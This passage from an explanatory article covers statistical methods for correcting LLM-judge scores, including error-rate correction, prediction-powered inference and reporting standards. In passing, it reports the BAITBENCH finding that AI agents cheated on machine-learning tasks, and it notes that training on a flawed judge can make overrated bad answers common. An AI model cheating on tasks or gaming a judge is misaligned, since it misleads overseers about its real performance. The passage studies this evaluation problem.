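The intervals for A and B overlap, but A is clearly better if the judge has the same error rates on both systems, because any mistake in the estimated error rates then affects both scores similarly. Dividing the observed difference by 0.6 gives a corrected difference of 17 points, with a 95% interval of about 9 to 24.

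When a judge's error rates differ between systems, the correction can make a comparison worse. In Bhatnagar's image study, the detector judge was more accurate on images from the model trained by reinforcement learning than on the best-of-16 images. A developer who measured the error rates only on the best-of-16 images would correct the trained model's pass rate from 70% to about 87%, although it was 76% in the human labels. The estimated gap between the methods would be about 17 points, compared with 11 in the raw scores and 5.5 in the human labels.

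Because an answer's length or style could change the error rates, Lee and colleagues suggest measuring them separately for groups such as short and long answers. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) also offers a version of its correction that lets the error rates vary across outputs. Both approaches need enough human labels in every group.

Those labels might be better used to score the system directly than to measure the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues calculate when using the judge gives a more precise result. If its sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85, even when it can score unlimited answers. At 0.85, the judge only matches the precision of direct scoring, and only if the true pass rate is about 50%. At 0.90, it helps when the true rate is between about 17% and 83%. None of the seven judges they tested on Chatbot Arena votes was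 accurate enough, though Claude Opus 4.6 came close. On AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark, the much smaller GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

### Correcting many judged answers with a few human labels

*Prediction-powered inference*, which the statistician Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, gets more out of the same labels. A judge scores all the answers, people score a random sample of them, and the average difference on that sample corrects the judge's overall average:

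estimate = λ · (judge's average on all answers) + average of (human score − λ · judge's score) on the labeled answers

If a judge gives 1,000 answers an average score of 7.0 and people score a random 50 of them 0.6 points lower on average than the judge did, the estimate with λ = 1 is 6.4. In the more general version, the data determine λ. It is near 1 for an accurate judge. For a useless judge it is near 0, so the estimate is close to the average human score.

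Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, gives a formula for what the judge adds. If people label n of N answers and the judge's scores have a correlation of ρ with theirs, the estimate is as precise as one from this many human labels alone:

n / [1 − ρ²(1 − n/N)]

The next table applies it to 50 human labels and 1,000 judged answers.

| Correlation with human labels | Squared correlation | Equivalent number of human labels |
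|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.09 | 55 |
| 0.45 | 0.20 | 62 |
| 0.63 | 0.40 | 81 |
| 0.77 | 0.60 | 116 |
| 0.89 | 0.80 | 208 |

Arawjo advises researchers to aim for a squared correlation of at least 0.4, and not to use a judge below about 0.2. These correspond to kappas of about 0.6 and 0.43. Both thresholds are rules of thumb from simulations, and the benefit of using a judge grows smoothly between them. GPT-4o's average rank correlation on the graded ratings in JUDGE-BENCH is 0.50, or 0.25 when squared, which falls between the thresholds. The prompted judges of public-opinion summaries have correlations below 0.4, or 0.16 when squared, which puts them under the lower threshold.

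Dorner, Nastl and Hardt proved in 2024 that if a judge is no more accurate than the system it evaluates, no correction of this kind can save more than half of the human labels. The formula above shows why. Suppose the system answers 90% of questions correctly and 90% of the judge's verdicts are right. The judge is most useful if it rejects every wrong answer and its only mistakes are rejecting correct ones. Even then, the squared correlation is only 0.44, so 100 human labels combined with the judge's verdicts give at most the precision of 180 human labels alone. In general, the judge can multiply the effective number of labels by at most twice the system's accuracy, which can't exceed 2. The limit matters most for the newest systems, because a better judge may not exist. It doesn't apply where the judge is more accurate than the system because checking an answer is easier than producing one.

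#### Why high agreement doesn't remove the need for a correction

Many researchers report a high agreement score and then run ordinary statistical tests on the judge's scores. Arawjo simulated judges with biases that made two equally good conditions look different. On five-point ratings, the tests found false differences most often when agreement with people was between 0.80 and 0.90. The likely reason is that an accurate judge adds little random error, so even a small bias can produce a statistically significant difference. For pass/fail verdicts, a higher kappa lowered the risk, but at 0.81 the false-positive rate could still be about 37%, when it should have been 5%. The rate stayed at 5% for simulated judges without a bias, but researchers can't tell from an agreement score whether their own judge has one.

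A bias can also hide a real improvement. In another of Arawjo's examples, which uses synthetic scores, new instructions make an AI's feedback plainer and shorter, and improve it by 1.5 points out of 25. The judge favors long answers, so its scores show a difference of −0.08 points. Its scores have an intraclass correlation of 0.83 with the human labels, which would reassure most researchers. Correcting them with 15 human-labeled items for each version gives an estimated improvement of 1.43 points, with a 95% interval of 0.53 to 2.32.

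Arawjo's software package, *evalstats*, applies these corrections automatically. It requires at least 15 human labels per condition, and Arawjo recommends 30. The labeled items must be a random sample of the outputs under study, and the developer must not have used them to improve the judge's prompt. Even a small change to the prompt after an informal look at the disagreements breaks this rule, because the judge will then seem more accurate on the labeled items than it is on the rest.

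#### Which correction to use

Lee and colleagues object that prediction-powered inference is biased when the labeled answers have a different true pass rate from the answers under study. Their judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7. If it graded a system with a true pass rate of 50%, but the labeled answers came from a weaker system with a true pass rate of 25%, prediction-powered inference with λ = 1 would give an estimate of 40%. The error-rate formula would still give 50%.

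That robustness makes the estimate less precise. Suppose the true rate is 50%, sensitivity and specificity are both 0.8, and the judge has scored a very large number of answers. With prediction-powered inference, 100 random human labels give as precise an estimate as about 156 human labels would without the judge. With the error-rate formula, they give only the precision of about 56, so the developer would get a better estimate by ignoring the judge. This may be why Lee and colleagues found no useful judge for Chatbot Arena, while Arawjo reports gains from judges of moderate quality.

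Prediction-powered inference is the better choice when people can label a random sample of the outputs being evaluated, because it doesn't require the judge to make errors at the same rate on every system. The error-rate formula is useful when a developer has only older labels and good reason to think the judge's error rates haven't changed.

Both methods treat the human label as correct, and Guerdan and colleagues warn that this makes prediction-powered inference unreliable when several labels are acceptable. Both also correct only averages. Training a model on the judge's scores uses each score individually, so correcting their average leaves the errors in the training signal. Calderon and colleagues' test is more relevant to that use because it checks whether the judge's individual labels are as good as a person's.

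### What to report

Few papers report even the basics. Arawjo cites a survey in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers gave any statistics on their results. Each item in this list prevents an error that has appeared in real or simulated evaluations:

| What to report | Error it prevents | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| The statistic, and any threshold, named in advance | Accepting four judges on raw agreement when only one passes on kappa | None |
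| Human agreement, measured against the same reference as the judge's | Crediting the judge for an easier target, such as a majority vote | At least three labels per item |
| A confidence interval that includes uncertainty in the human labels | Treating a corrected rate of 67% as exact when it could be 57% or 76% | Little to calculate, but many labels to narrow |
| How the researchers sampled the items, and which ones they used to tune the judge | Reporting accuracy on easy pairs, or on items the judge's prompt was fitted to | A separate set of labels for tuning |
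| Results by criterion and by difficulty | Hiding a type of item on which the judge fails | Enough labels in every group |
| Agreement on single items and on rankings of systems | Choosing a judge for training because it produces a good leaderboard | Labels for several systems |
| Fresh human labels on the optimized model's outputs | Missing errors that training has made common | New labels after every major training run |

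Agreement can be excellent overall but weak on one type of item, so results should be broken down by type. In *BAITBENCH*, Prasad, Anto and colleagues (2026) had two AI judges decide whether AI agents had cheated on machine-learning tasks. The judges agreed on 93.6% of runs, with a kappa of 0.87. But on one of the three types of task their kappa was only 0.52, and one judge found cheating in 21.0% of runs and the other in 11.7%. Cheating was rare on that type of task and common on the other two, so the overall kappa could be higher just because both judges found more cheating on those two. Prasad and colleagues report the weak result and show that their main conclusion holds without those tasks.

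If researchers also separate clear items from contested ones, as Elangovan and colleagues did, they should measure human agreement on the clear items using a person whose labels weren't used to select them. They should report a separate figure for rankings because, in Frick and colleagues' experiment, a reward model's ability to rank chatbots was almost useless for predicting how good a model it would train.

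Researchers disagree about whether to give a judge a single pass-or-fail verdict. Calderon and colleagues want one, because researchers otherwise have no agreed way to decide whether an F1 score of 0.6 is good enough. Arawjo argues that no level of agreement justifies running statistical tests on uncorrected scores. The two positions are compatible if a pass means only that the judge is about as good as another human annotator. Human annotators have biases too, so a judge that passes may still favor one system over another, and its scores may still need correction.

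Collecting new human labels after training is the step developers are most likely to skip, since they use the judge to avoid collecting more. But it can require fewer labels than a thorough check before training. If a judge overrates a kind of bad answer that the original model produces once in 1,000 outputs, people would have to label about 3,000 random outputs to have a 95% chance of seeing one. If training on the judge's scores makes that kind of answer appear in one of every five outputs, they would need only 14 labels for the same chance.
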